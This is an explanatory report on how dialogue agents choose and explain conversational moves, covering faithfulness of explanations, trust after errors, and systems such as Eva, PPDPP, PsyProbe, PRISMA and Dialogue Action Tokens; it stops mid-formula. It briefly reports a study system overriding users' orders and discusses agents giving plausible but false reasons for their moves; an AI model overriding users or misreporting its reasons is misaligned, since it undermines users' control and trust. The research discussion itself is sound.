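# Explaining a dialogue agent's conversational moves, and what explanations do to trust after errors

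## What a conversational move is and what counts as explaining it

A dialogue agent is a computer program that holds a conversation with a person in writing or speech, such as a customer-service chatbot, voice assistant or coaching app. Most new ones run on a language model, a program trained on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next, which writes by repeatedly making such predictions. Its output depends on its prompt, the text it receives beforehand, which usually consists of the developer's instructions followed by the conversation so far. *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (Szeider, 2026) prints one such set of instructions in full, which tells the model to keep using a set of tools until a task is complete and to attach two reports on its own state to every tool call. Developers often train a model further by reinforcement learning, which scores the results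 of the model's actions and makes high-scoring behaviour more likely.

People who study conversation treat each utterance as something the speaker does. *Conversation and its Structure* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) traces this idea to Wittgenstein and to the philosopher J. L. Austin, who worked it out more fully in 1962. A conversational move is what an agent does with a turn, such as asking, reassuring, redirecting or proposing, as distinct from the words it uses. For example, "What can you spend?" and "Could you tell me your budget?" are the same move in different words.

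The set of moves a dialogue agent needs depends on its task. Verbmobil, a 1990s system for scheduling meetings, had 18 moves, including suggesting a date and rejecting one. *Latent-IM* (Avsian, Dokme and colleagues, 2026), a study of speech models in tasks where one person guides another, uses only five: acknowledge, check, explain, query and reply. An agent that helps someone think through a decision needs others, such as probing a remark or changing the subject.

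### Choosing a move and wording it

A dialogue policy is the rule or learned function that picks a move based on the state of the conversation. Jurafsky and Martin (2026) explain in *Frame-Based Dialogue Systems* that the whole policy of early commercial booking systems was to ask questions until every field of a form had a value, query a database and report the result. A slightly richer policy handles speech the system may have misheard by comparing the speech recogniser's confidence with three thresholds. Below the lowest threshold, the system says that it did not understand. Between the lowest and the middle, it asks outright whether it heard correctly. Between the middle and the highest, it only repeats what it heard inside its next question ("When do you want to travel to Shanghai?"). Above the highest, it carries on. Anyone with access to the thresholds and the confidence score can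 tell why such a system asked for confirmation.

Learned policies are harder to interpret. A policy π gives each move *a* a probability π(*a* | *s*) in state *s*, and reinforcement learning searches for the π that collects the most reward over a conversation. *Back to the Future for Dialogue Research* (Cohen, 2018) describes the common procedure, in which the system practises on a simulated user and receives a reward or penalty that depends on how the whole dialogue turned out.

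 What results is a large collection of numbers, with no line in it that reads "if the caller sounds unsure, confirm".

After the policy chooses a move, the agent has to put it into words. Jurafsky and Martin call the choice content planning and the wording sentence realisation. If the plan is to recommend Au Midi, a French restaurant in Midtown, realisation determines whether the sentence begins "Au Midi is in Midtown" or "There is a French restaurant". Avsian and colleagues write the two steps as functions. Selection gives p(*m* | *c*), the probability of move *m* after conversation *c*, and realisation gives *u* = g(*c*, *m*), the utterance that carries out the move.

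In a language model the two steps usually happen together, and there is no separate record of the move. Avsian and colleagues looked for traces of it inside the model. A small program that read the model's internal activity predicted the human speaker's next move with 60 per cent accuracy on average, compared with 42 per cent for always guessing the most common move. Because this result is about a person's next move, it gives little evidence of why a model acts as it does. Their second result concerns the model's behaviour more directly. When they added a direction for a chosen move to the model's internal activity, the model made that move 60 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent with ordinary prompting.

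Other designers deliberately keep the steps separate. The counselling agent in *PsyProbe* (2026) writes a plan for each move before it writes the reply. The plan includes the therapeutic goal, the points to cover and hints on style. Others steer the model with soft prompts, which are short sequences of learned number vectors placed before the text in place of words. The separation matters when explaining a move because a reason for the wording ("I wanted to put it gently") doesn't explain why the agent chose that move.

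### What the user may be asking

This report uses an invented example from here on. A user is deciding whether to move to another city for a job and has talked mostly about what it costs to rent a flat there, whether the salary would cover the rent, and how large the deposit is. The agent says, "Let's leave the rent and talk about how you feel about moving," and the user asks why.

*Reflecti-Mate* (Tarvirdians, Chandrasegaran and colleagues, 2026) describes a real agent similar to this one. The agent sorts a user's thoughts about a decision into internal ones (feelings, values), external ones (practical constraints, other people) and experiential ones (past experience). Each category's score is the number of thoughts in it plus the number of details the user has added to them. Suppose the user in the example has made four points about money with five added details, two points about an earlier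 move, and one remark about missing friends. The external category then scores 9, the experiential 2 and the internal 1. At each turn, the agent broadens the conversation with probability ε, and otherwise digs further into a thought the user has already voiced. When it broadens, it goes to the category with the lowest score, which here is the internal one.

Even with a rule this simple, "why?" has several true answers. The user may want to know the move's purpose, and the answer is something like "so that you don't decide on cost alone". *Intention-aware policy graphs* (2024), which draws on the psychologist Bertram Malle's work on how people explain behaviour, treats this as the "why" that means "what for", as when someone boils water because they want to make spaghetti. Cohen argues that a system that plans its utterances can answer this question because the plan records what each utterance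 was meant to achieve. A chatbot that only imitates human dialogue has no such plan.

The user may also be asking what in the conversation triggered the move. "Nearly everything you've told me is about money" answers that question if a different conversation would have led to a different move. In Reflecti-Mate, the scores determine where the agent turns, but the timing is partly random, so a complete answer to "why now?" would have to mention ε.

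A question about a move often includes a comparison. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (Winikoff, 2026) studies questions of the form "why did you do X instead of F?", where X is the fact and F the foil, for agents whose programs contain explicit goals and beliefs. In one example, an agent fetches coffee from a kitchen that requires a staff card. If asked why it got its own card, it can give six reasons (a goal, three beliefs and two preferences). If asked why it got its own card instead of a colleague's, it needs only two, that its own card was available and that it prefers using that one. Stating the foil limits the explanation to the reasons relevant to that comparison. The user in the rent example doesn't state a foil, and different foils need different answers. "Why not stay with the rent?" needs an answer about how much the user has already said on money, while "why feelings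 and not my last move?" needs one about a score of 1 against a score of 2. When the foil is unstated, Winikoff's method keeps every reason that bears on at least one possible alternative.

An explanation can also cover why the agent was made this way. Malle calls this sort of background the causal history of reasons, and it includes the designers' choices. Tarvirdians and colleagues chose their rule because earlier research links drawing on several sources of judgement to better decisions. For an agent trained by reinforcement learning, the corresponding explanation is that changing the subject at such points scored well in training. This may be true and still disappoint a user who wanted to know what in *their* messages prompted the change.

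### Justification, transparency and truth

Two kinds of explanation recur in research on dialogue. A justification gives the purpose of a move, and a transparency explanation describes how the system arrived at it. The system could answer the user's question with the justification "I'd like you to weigh the whole move before you settle on it." A transparency explanation would be "I keep count of what you talk about. Feelings have come up least, so I turned to them."

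Justifications and transparency explanations are easy to confuse in practice. *Probabilistic Human-Computer Trust Handling* (Nothdurft, Richter and Minker, 2014) reports a test of both in an online party-planning task in which the system overrode the user's orders. The justification was that fewer guests were coming, and the transparency explanation added that several people had cancelled in the registration system. Both explanations included what triggered the override. For future experiments, the researchers suggested a cleaner justification, which was that the user would otherwise have too much food.

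A faithful explanation names what actually caused the move, while a plausible one sounds right to a reader, whether or not it is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue for keeping the two strictly separate. If the agent in the example simply changes the subject after every sixth message, "You seemed worried about money, so I wanted to hear how you feel" is plausible but false. "I change the subject every six messages" is faithful, though most users would find it a poor reason. A justification can also be plausible but false if it cites a purpose that played no part in the choice. If the agent stores no goal, an honest justification gives the designers' purpose instead.

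Jacovi and Goldberg suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. In their example, a judge sees a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and mistakes the accompanying explanation for the program's actual reasoning. Asking people whether an explanation is good does not catch this problem, since they can only judge how convincing it is. Checking whether people make better decisions with the explanation does not catch it either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would make better decisions with these highlights, even though the highlights are unrelated to how the system reached its answer.

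They also doubt that any explanation will be faithful in every case, because an explanation simplifies and so loses information. They would rather researchers measure how faithful a method is, and for which inputs. In the rent example, researchers could do this by replacing the messages about rent with messages about something else, rerunning the agent many times and counting how often it still turns to feelings.

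### Factual errors and badly chosen moves

A factual error is a false statement. Language models produce many that read well, called hallucinations. If the agent tells the user that a flat in the new city costs half its actual price, the user can find the error by checking listings. Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025), in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, surveyed 187 users of language models, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, and 68 per cent said they had come across hallucinations. More than half of those had recognised them by the poor quality of the content, such as inconsistent or wrong answers.

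"Let's leave the rent and talk about how you feel about moving" is a directive in the classification that Jurafsky and Martin reproduce, meaning an attempt to get the other person to do something. Directives are neither true nor false, but they can still be mistakes. This one would be a mistake if the user had settled how they felt weeks ago and only the rent remained to discuss. A true statement can also be a bad move. Cohen gives the example of someone who asks where a film is playing and is told the cinema and the time, but not that the show has sold out.

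Tarvirdians, Hung and Oertel (2026), in *Why This and Not That?*, studied how often a change of subject would have gone against the user's wishes. They paused the Reflecti-Mate agent when it would normally have redirected the conversation, showed users the pattern it had detected and asked what they wanted to explore next. Across 232 such moments with 62 users, people recognised the pattern 89 per cent of the time but chose the agent's intended direction only 45 per cent of the time. In the other 55 per cent, the agent would have taken the conversation somewhere the user did not choose.

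The reasons people gave help to explain the gap. Some had deliberately focused on one side of the decision, some cited guilt, habit or necessity, and others did not know why they had done so. In one group of 19 moments that looked alike to the agent, users' reasons fell into eight of the study's nine categories. This does not prove that the agent chose badly, since a user may prefer to avoid the topic that would help, and the study did not compare the results with those of an agent that redirects silently. But it does show why a misjudged move is hard to spot during a conversation. The user never sees the alternatives and has no reference to check what the agent should have asked.

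### Trust, reliance and confidence

Trust is an attitude, the expectation that the agent will help in a situation where it might fail, while reliance is the behaviour of following the agent. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experiments, Raees and Papangelis (2026) point out that trust and reliance don't always match. Someone may have to rely on a system they trust little, or may trust one highly because it tends to agree with them. The user who thinks the question about feelings is silly but answers it anyway is relying on the agent without much trust.

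Appropriate reliance means following the agent when it is right and rejecting its advice when it is wrong. Over-reliance is accepting wrong advice, and under-reliance is rejecting correct advice. Often agreeing with a good system is not evidence of appropriate reliance, because a person who accepts everything from an agent that is right 90% of the time will also be right 90% of the time, without having shown any ability to spot its errors.

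The definition assumes that someone knows what the right answer was. That is true for the price of a flat, but personal and moral questions may have no single correct answer, as *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) notes. The same goes for many conversational moves. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026) describes a similar difficulty with health questions, where users often lack the knowledge to check an answer. It therefore examines both trust and decision confidence, which is how able users feel to tell when relying on a language model is appropriate.

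A user can be confident in the agent, meaning sure that a particular answer or move is right, or confident in their own judgement, whether about the decision or about when to listen to the agent. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, kept such measures separate in experiments on questions with a checkable answer. Participants rated their confidence in their own answer from 0 to 100 per cent, then discussed the question with an assistant. The researchers recorded how much that confidence changed and whether the participant switched answers. They measured trust in the assistant separately, in a survey at the end. A participant who keeps an answer but drops from 90 per cent to 60 has not followed the assistant, yet the conversation has had an effect. Similarly, the user with the job offer might refuse to leave the subject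 of rent and still become less sure that rent is what matters.

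## Agents that record why they chose a move

Some dialogue agents store a reason for each move before they produce any words, and can look it up when a user asks why. The stored reason helps only if it contains what the user wants to know, and it is faithful only if the agent would have acted differently without it.

### Reading the reason off a plan

Cohen, whose case for planned utterances was discussed earlier, has since helped build an agent that works this way. *Eva* (Cohen and Galescu, 2023) describes a spoken assistant that helps people with practical tasks. A journal version, with Shvo as an additional author, appeared in December 2025. A language model turns the user's sentence into a logical formula, explicit rules handle everything in between, and a generator turns the chosen act back into a sentence. Cohen and Galescu don't let a large language model write the replies alone, because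 it is not sensitive to what the system is trying to convey.

Their main example begins with a user who asks whether there are any covid vaccination centres nearby. Eva first infers what the user is trying to achieve. One of its rules is that a person who wants to know whether something exists also wants to know which one it is. Other rules are that a person who asks about a place may want to go there, and that a person who goes to a place wants to do what people normally do there. Eva chains these rules together to infer from the yes-or-no question that the user's goal is to get vaccinated. Each inferred goal has a probability, which falls as Eva applies more rules. If the probability is below 0.6, Eva checks its guess, so in this example it asks whether the user would like a vaccination.

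The user says yes. Eva adopts the goal as its own and looks for obstacles. The centre may have no vaccine left, and the user may not be eligible. To find someone who can settle such a point, Eva uses a formula for knowing whether something is true:

knowif(*X*, *P*) = bel(*X*, *P*) or bel(*X*, not *P*)

*X* knows whether *P* is true if *X* either believes *P* or believes that *P* is false. Eva can store the fact that the pharmacy knows whether it has vaccine even when Eva doesn't know the answer, so Eva asks the pharmacy. Eligibility depends on age and occupation, which Eva has to ask the user about.

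Eva plans these questions as speech acts, meaning utterances treated as actions. Like a physical action, each type of speech act has a precondition and an intended effect. For an open question, the precondition is that the listener knows the answer, and the intended effect is that the speaker learns it. Eva needs the user's age, finds that an open question would provide it, assumes that people know how old they are, and asks, "How old are you?"

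It also keeps the plan that led to the question. The plan consists of persistent goals, written pgoal(*X*, *P*, *Q*). Agent *X* has such a goal if it does not yet believe *P* and has chosen to bring *P* about. It keeps the goal at least until it believes that *P* is true, believes that *P* is impossible, or stops believing *Q*. The last term, *Q*, is the reason for having the goal, and is often another goal. Simplified, the chain behind the question about age runs as follows, with each arrow standing for "in order to":

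ask the user's age → know the user's age → know whether the user is eligible → get the user vaccinated

The user now asks, "why do you ask?" Eva works upward through the chain of goals behind its question. The nearest goal is to know the user's age, but citing it would be useless because the question already makes it obvious. Cohen and Galescu point out that an earlier method would have given this answer, since it always cites the goal directly above the action. The user also already knows the top goal, getting vaccinated. Eva therefore picks the lowest goal in the chain that the user does not already believe, and answers, "I need to determine whether you are eligible for the Covid vaccine." Its goal of knowing the age is still unmet, so it apologises and asks again. When the user says 45, Eva asks about occupation. Asked why again, it answers that it needs to determine whether the user is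 an essential worker.

These answers are probably faithful because *Q* also controls what Eva does, so Eva would not make a move if the stated reason for it no longer held. If the user no longer wants a vaccination, Eva drops the goal of checking eligibility, along with the question about age. If the user's age had been enough to make them eligible, Eva would have dropped the remaining checks, including the question about their job.

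The plan only partly explains the move, though. When Eva has several things ready to say, it follows a fixed order: remarks that build rapport, confirmations, information on the current topic, a return to an earlier question, information on a new topic, and finally a single new question or request. An answer to "why are you asking me that now?" would need to include this order, which is not part of the chain of goals.

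A faithful explanation can also rest on a bad rule. Cohen and Galescu give the age limit for essential workers as 45, 50 and 55 in different places. The 45-year-old teacher in the dialogue would not meet the strictest limit. Eva would explain its question in the same words under any of the three limits, and the explanation would be equally faithful.

For the user with the job offer, an agent built like Eva might have an action called "compare the two cities", with the precondition that the user has said how they feel about moving. If the user had not said this, the agent would form the goal of finding out and stop discussing rent. Asked why, it could answer, "I need to know how you feel about moving before we compare the two cities." This answer gives both the purpose of changing the subject and the missing information that prompted it. The agent could also explain why it did not keep discussing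 rent if the plan showed that it already had the figures it needed. It could not answer "why not my last move?" unless someone had written a rule about past experience.

The need for such rules is the main drawback of the design. The machinery for asking, informing and confirming works across domains, but Cohen and Galescu call a description of each domain's actions a major requirement. Developers have to specify when each action is possible, what its effects are and whom it benefits. They also have to supply default assumptions, such as that users know which day they want an appointment. Developers can copy an official rule for vaccine eligibility, but those building a coaching agent would have to invent their own rule for when someone has thought enough about their feelings, and the agent's explanations would be only as sensible as that rule.

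### Choosing from a list of strategies

Other designers avoid writing a model of the domain by training a planner, which picks the move and is separate from the language model that writes the reply. *Plug-and-Play Policy Planner for Large Language Model Powered Dialogue Agents* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) presents an early system of this kind, PPDPP. Its planner, a small language model called RoBERTa, reads the conversation and outputs a strategy label, which names one move from a fixed list. The list has 11 labels for bargaining over an item for sale, eight for emotional support and five for language tutoring. A table converts the label into an instruction for a larger model, usually a 2023 version of ChatGPT, which writes the reply. For example, the label "Propose a counter price" becomes an instruction to propose a new price or price range.

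The planner learns in two stages. The first is supervised learning on conversations between people, which trains the planner to give the highest possible probability to the label that annotators chose for each turn. The second is self-play, in which two language models talk to each other. In the emotional support task, one plays a therapist who follows the planner's labels and the other plays a patient with a particular problem. After each exchange, a third model judges whether the patient feels worse (scored as −1), the same (−0.5) or better (0.5), or whether the problem is solved (1).

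Because a single verdict is unreliable, the judge gives ten and the program averages them. With five verdicts, for example, three of "better" and two of "solved" average 0.7, which is above the 0.5 needed to end the conversation as a success. Each turn that leaves the conversation unfinished subtracts 0.1 from the reward, and a conversation that has not succeeded after eight turns counts as a failure. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the planner to raise the total reward.

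Deng and colleagues tested the emotional support planner on 130 new cases, again with a simulated patient and judge. ChatGPT without a planner succeeded in 76.9 per cent of them. With a planner that had learned only from human conversations, it succeeded in 73.1 per cent. The rate was 84.6 per cent with a planner that had also learned from self-play, and 83.8 per cent with one that had learned from self-play alone. For this task, it is therefore more accurate to explain the planner's choices by saying that similar choices scored well with a simulated patient than by saying that trained counsellors make them at such moments.

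The bargaining results show how such an explanation might matter to a user. Self-play raised the average score of the agent, which acts as the buyer, from 23 to 34 per cent, where 0 is the seller's target price or a failed negotiation and 100 is the agent's own target price. But the share of negotiations that ended in a deal fell from 66.5 to 61.2 per cent. If a seller asked why the agent had turned down an offer, the label "Disagree with a proposal" would only restate the refusal. The seller would learn more from hearing that training rewarded the agent for a low price.

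A label may also leave out what the user is asking about. In the rent example, "Let's leave the rent and talk about how you feel about moving" would probably get the emotional support label "Question", whose instruction is to ask the patient to elaborate on the situation they have just described. "How large is the deposit?" would get the same label and follow the instruction more closely. The record would therefore show that the planner chose a question, but the larger model would have produced the change of subject from rent to feelings. A longer list with a label such as "turn to feelings" would record that choice, though still without a reason for it.

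The wording of a reply also may not carry out the move named by its label. When PPDPP is in use, no component compares the finished reply with the label. The larger model also fills in whatever the instruction leaves open, such as the price in a counter-offer. When Vicuna or LLaMA-2 replaced ChatGPT, the system got better prices but closed fewer deals. Deng and colleagues think this indicates that ChatGPT compromises more readily. They suggest that it tends to choose prices that fit the conversation so far because the strategy does not prescribe one.

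Even so, a learned policy with named actions is much easier to investigate than one without them. The planner gives every label a probability, so a developer can see which move came second and by how much. The developer can run the test suggested earlier by replacing the messages about rent and checking whether the label changes. They can also leave the conversation unchanged, force a different label and see whether the wording changes. Both tests are harder to interpret in designs such as Dialogue Action Tokens, where the planner outputs numbers instead of named actions.

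### Adding a written reason to the label

Two systems from 2026 record more than a label. The planner in *PsyProbe*, the counselling agent mentioned earlier, is a prompted language model. For each turn, it chooses two labels from a list of eight based on motivational interviewing, a style of counselling. The list includes simple and complex reflections, open and closed questions, affirmation and advice. The planner writes a short rationale for using the first label next. The program then removes that label from the list before the planner chooses the second. If the first label was a question or a reflection, the program also removes the other type. An honest explanation of the second label may therefore need to mention that a better candidate had been removed.

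The system also fills in a form about the user's problem. Its six headings are the problem itself, what made the user prone to it, what set it off, what keeps it going, what protects the user and how it affects daily life. Each heading has a gap score, which is higher if the entry is missing, poorly supported by what the user said, or out of date. The system stores every candidate question with its heading and that heading's gap score.

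The user with the job offer would find this record more useful than a label. The form might have a full entry for the problem (rent, salary, deposit) and nothing on daily life. If the agent then asked how the decision was affecting the user's sleep or work, it could explain, "You've told me a lot about the costs and nothing yet about how this is affecting you." It could also explain why it did not make some moves. For instance, it asks about strengths and ways of coping only when the gap in that area is large or the user has given a cue, because the designers did not want it to rush towards solutions.

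Once the system has drafted a reply, a component called the critic can keep, replace or remove the question in it, or add one, and gives its own rationale. If the planner calls for an open question but the critic removes it because the agent just asked something similar, the planner's rationale is for a question that the user never sees. To explain the reply the user received, the system has to use the critic's decision as well.

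The tests of *PsyProbe* also leave some doubt about how much the planner's labels affect its replies. The researchers removed one component at a time and measured how closely the replies resembled those of a human counsellor. The GPT-4o version scored 0.5525 without the planner on a measure of similarity in meaning, and 0.5540 with it. On one measure of shared words, it scored very slightly better without the planner. The researchers suggest, plausibly, that measures of word overlap may miss differences in phrasing. But if the replies really are much the same without the labels, a label is weak evidence of why the agent replied as it did.

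The system as a whole changes the agent's moves. In sessions with 27 participants in Korea, questions made up 81.5 per cent of the agent's utterances, compared with 83.0 per cent for a human counsellor and 26.3 per cent for GPT with a simple counselling prompt. These figures do not show whether the agent's written rationales are true.

In *PRISMA*, Kajare, Priya and colleagues (2026) train a negotiating agent to write out its reasoning before every reply. The agent first identifies the user's emotion, what triggered it and how the user sees the situation. It then describes another way of looking at the situation and a more constructive attitude, names one of 12 strategies and gives a reason for choosing it. In one example, a job candidate confidently asks for a high salary. The agent connects this with a wish for recognition and leadership, selects "Positive Framing", and makes a counter-offer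 that emphasises promotion and growth.

If the agent had written something similar before it changed the subject from rent, it could give the user a full answer. It might have recorded that the size of the deposit was making the user too anxious to think about anything else, and that a change of viewpoint would help. The answer would sound plausible, but the training method does not establish that such sentences affect which move the agent chooses.

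The agent, a version of LLaMA-2, first learns to imitate example dialogues, complete with reasoning, that ChatGPT wrote and human experts checked. It then writes several rationales, each with a reply, for conversations that have a reference reply but no reasoning. The program measures how closely each reply resembles the reference, and training shifts the agent towards rationales whose replies match closely over those whose replies match poorly. The program also adds the rationales with closely matching replies to the training data, restarts from the original LLaMA-2 and repeats the process. A rationale that misread the user's emotion would pass this filter if its reply still matched the reference closely.

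In Kajare and colleagues' tests, the replies usually fit the intended strategy, with some exceptions. The full system scored 0.823 for consistency with the strategy in job interviews and 0.861 in a task about sharing camping supplies. Human raters gave it 4.48 and 4.64 out of 5 for the same quality.

They also tested the agent with parts of its reasoning removed. For job interviews, consistency was 0.648 when the agent wrote only a strategy and a reply, and 0.702 when it also gave a reason for the strategy, which suggests that writing the reason helps. Consistency was higher still, at 0.741, when the agent kept the analysis of emotion but left out both the strategy and its reason. Analysing the user's feelings therefore seems to help at least as much as giving a reason for the strategy. These comparisons show that longer reasoning goes with better replies on average. Testing whether a particular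 reason led to a particular reply would require changing that reason and checking whether the reply changed.

### Building the prompt by rule

A designer can also put the policy into rules that assemble the language model's prompt, without changing the model. In *Influencing LLM Multi-Agent Dialogue via Policy-Parameterized Prompts*, Bo, Hu and Liu (2026) treat the prompt as the action that a policy chooses. Anyone can read the prompt and the rules that produced it. The researchers tested the idea on debates between three agents with different roles, such as a farmer, a conservationist and a community representative arguing about land use. No human took part.

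Each prompt has five components: the task and persona (T), the memory of the discussion (M), passages retrieved as evidence from the agent's own document store (D), an optional rule template (R) that prescribes the structure of the reply, and a set of weights (W), one each for persona, memory and evidence. Each weight is a number from 0 to 2, which the program converts into one of three instructions.

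| Component | Low (up to 0.85) | Middle (0.85 to 1.25) | High (1.25 to 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona (T) | The role can stay in the background | Reflect the role and take a position where appropriate | State the position and the role's priority first, then justify them |
| Memory (M) | No summary needed, but avoid verbatim repetition | Take the recent discussion into account and avoid repeating it | Open with a summary of one or two sentences and address unresolved points |
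| Evidence (D) | Citing the passages is optional | Support key claims with relevant passages where available | Give at least two pieces of evidence before concluding |

The weights can stay fixed or change during the debate. Bo and colleagues assume that agents should lean on evidence early on and on the discussion later. In round *k*, the weights are:

*w*_M(*k*) = min(*w*_M(0) + 0.1*k*, 2.0)

*w*_D(*k*) = max(*w*_D(0) − 0.1*k*, 0.5)

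The persona weight stays constant. The program then adds an amount α to the evidence weight if the agent's last reply used no evidence, and adds α to the memory weight if that reply did not respond to the discussion. Neither weight can go above 2.

Suppose an agent starts with a memory weight of 1.0 and an evidence weight of 1.2, and no corrections apply. In round 2, the weights are 1.2 and 1.0, both in the middle tier. In round 3, the memory weight rises to 1.3 and enters the high tier, while the evidence weight drops to 0.9 and stays in the middle. The prompt now contains an instruction to open with a recap. If a listener asked why the agent began by summarising the discussion, the true answer would be that it was round 3, since the instruction would have been the same whatever anyone had said.

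With α at 0.2, as in the main test of changing weights, a correction could make the agent recap earlier. If the agent had ignored the discussion in round 1, its memory weight in round 2 would be 1.4 instead of 1.2. The explanation for the recap would then be that the agent had ignored the previous round's discussion. Under the current formulas, the correction lasts one round, because the next calculation starts from the initial weight.

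A coaching agent could work the same way, with a weight for feelings that rises each turn until the prompt includes an instruction to ask about them. If the user asked why the agent had stopped discussing rent, it could give a short and complete answer, "I turn to feelings at this stage of every conversation." The coverage rule in Reflecti-Mate is just as easy to read, but an explanation based on it would at least refer to what the user had been talking about.

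The model may not follow an instruction, even a readable one. Bo and colleagues compared debates without a rule template to debates with one of two templates, keeping all weights at 1.0. The light template asks for a direct answer with one or two pieces of evidence and, if necessary, a response to the discussion, all within a length limit. The structured template requires the agent to first list points from the discussion that support the goal, threaten it, remain in dispute or allow cooperation, and then write up to three sentences, giving priority to evidence. The table shows averages over five questions on land use and five on education, with five runs of each.

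| Measure | Land: none | Land: light | Land: structured | Education: none | Education: light | Education: structured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replies that use evidence | 10% | 28% | 20% | 16% | 30% | 20% |
| Replies that oppose the last speaker | 28% | 31% | 22% | 15% | 13% | 7% |
| Replies that address the last speaker | 85% | 85% | 80% | 85% | 88% | 89% |
| Novelty compared with the agent's own last reply (0 to 1) | 0.43 | 0.33 | 0.62 | 0.47 | 0.38 | 0.62 |

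The clearest effects are on evidence, which agents used most with the light template, and on repetition, which was lowest with the structured one. The effect on evidence varied by question. In the debate about restricting farmland in sensitive areas, agents used evidence in 5 per cent of replies with the structured template and in 11 per cent with no template. Bo and colleagues' figures show fewer rebuttals with the structured template in both debates, and slightly fewer with the light one in the education debate, although they write that both templates led to more rebuttals overall. The templates hardly affected whether agents addressed the last speaker or how closely they kept to their assigned point of view.

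Changing the weights had similarly mixed results in the land debate. With the persona weight at 1.5, agents opposed the last speaker in 45 to 47 per cent of replies, up from 22 to 31 per cent. Raising the evidence weight to 1.5 increased the use of evidence from 10 to 30 per cent without a template, but made no difference with the light template and reduced it from 20 to 17 per cent with the structured one. Lowering the weight to 0.5, which makes evidence optional, raised the use of evidence under the light template from 28 to 39 per cent. It would therefore be wrong to credit the evidence weight if an agent in that condition cited a document.

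Bo and colleagues also let the weights change from round to round, as in the worked case. The averages stayed close to those for fixed weights, although agents used less evidence in the final round, after the evidence weight had fallen. Agents addressed the last speaker about as often as before when the memory weight was fixed at 1.5, which calls for a recap every time. None of the five measures counts recaps, so a developer would have to check that agents open with a summary more often when the memory weight is high before citing that weight as the reason for a recap.

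## Learned prompt vectors that steer a conversation, and why they are hard to read

The agents described so far record something readable for each move, such as a goal, a label, a rationale or an instruction. A planner can also steer a language model with soft prompts, which are learned vectors of numbers, and compute new ones at each turn. Such an agent may negotiate or counsel well, but its log contains lists of decimals instead of readable entries like "turn to feelings".

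### From words to vectors

A language model first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It then uses a lookup table to convert each token into a vector, or list of numbers, called the token's embedding. In Qwen3-VL-8B, an open model that reads images and text, each embedding has 4,096 numbers.

The table has a fixed number of entries, but the model will process any vector of the right length, including one that matches no token. Soft prompts exploit this. Janusko, Kleinkop and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of LLM Judges to Human Annotation Policy*, write the model's input as

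(*p*₁, …, *p*ₘ, *e*₁, …, *e*ₙ)

where *e*₁ to *e*ₙ are the embeddings of the text and *p*₁ to *p*ₘ are the learned vectors. To train them, the program shows the model an example with the vectors in front, measures how unlikely the model finds the correct answer, and adjusts the vectors to make that answer likelier. The model itself stays frozen, meaning that training changes none of its own numbers. With 32 vectors of 4,096 numbers each, training adjusts 131,072 numbers and leaves billions alone.

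These vectors can replace written instructions. Janusko and colleagues trained models to grade chatbot replies from 1 to 5 for bias, toxicity and personalisation. When they trained the vectors for Qwen 3.5 9B without written grading instructions, the model agreed with human graders about as well as it did with both instructions and vectors. Llama 3.1 8B did worse without the instructions. Although the researchers knew what the vectors were for, they could not separate the meaning of the task, the boundaries between scores and the graders' habits, which were all mixed together in the vectors.

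A grading prompt can stay the same for every input, but Valvoda, Fang and Vandyke (2022) argue in *Prompting for a conversation* that no single context can capture a conversation, because the agent has to react to what the other person has just written. They trained a small network to compute a new soft prompt from each message. Replies generated with these prompts scored 0.12 on BLEU-4, which measures word overlap with a reference reply on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.08 for a fixed soft prompt and 0.11 for a fully retrained model. All three scores are low, and the test covered only replies to single messages.

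In *Attribute Controlled Dialogue Prompting*, Liu, Rashid and colleagues (2023) instead compute the vectors only from a readable label, which names one of four types of utterance. The replies matched the requested label 79 per cent of the time, compared with 58 per cent for the unsteered model. An explanation can quote this label, so nobody has to read the vectors, whereas vectors computed directly from the conversation have no label to quote. However, about a fifth of the replies did not match the label.

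### Dialogue Action Tokens

Li, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Dialogue Action Tokens*, combined vectors that change every turn with reinforcement learning. They treat a conversation as a game in which each utterance is an action and a judge can award points after every round. Reinforcement learning applied directly to a language model often spoils its language, because the model drifts towards text that scores well and no longer reads like anything a person would write. Li and colleagues therefore freeze the model and train only a small planner. Each turn takes four steps:

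1. The frozen model reads the conversation so far. The program takes the vector that the model's last layer produces for the last token, and uses it as a summary. In Llama-2-7B-chat, the main model in the study, this vector has 4,096 numbers.
2. The planner turns the summary into 64 numbers, called the action vector.
3. A fixed matrix expands the 64 numbers into two vectors, each as long as an embedding.
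4. The program puts these two vectors in front of the conversation, and the same frozen model writes the turn.

As a formula:

*q* ~ *f*(· | π(*g*(*e*))*W* ∥ *e*)

Here *e* is the conversation as a sequence of embeddings, *g*(*e*) is the summary, π is the planner and *W* is the matrix. The symbol ∥ joins two sequences, *f* gives the frozen model's probabilities for possible replies, and *q* is the reply drawn from them. Without steering, the formula is *q* ~ *f*(· | *e*).

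The 64 numbers in the action vector determine all 8,192 numbers in the two prefix vectors. Li and colleagues kept the action vector short because reinforcement learning searches a small space more easily. They took the idea from earlier negotiation systems whose planners output actions such as "propose(price=125)". The 64 numbers have the same role as those actions, but they don't have names.

Training has two stages. The planner and the matrix start out random, so the first stage, self-cloning, teaches them to leave the model's behaviour as it was. The program records conversations by the unsteered model and then minimises

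−Σ log *f*(*q* | π(*g*(*e*))*W* ∥ *e*)

where the sum runs over all the model's recorded turns. The result is low when the model, with the prefix in place, finds its own earlier replies likely. After this stage the program freezes the matrix as well.

The second stage is reinforcement learning. The program collects 10,000 conversations of three rounds each, adding random noise to the action vectors so that it tries slightly different ones, and a judge scores the results. An actor-critic method then trains two networks on these records. The critic, *Q*(*s*, *a*), estimates how much reward will follow if the agent uses action vector *a* in state *s*. Training pushes it towards

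*Q*(*s*, *a*) = *r* + γ E[*Q*(*s*′, *a*′)]

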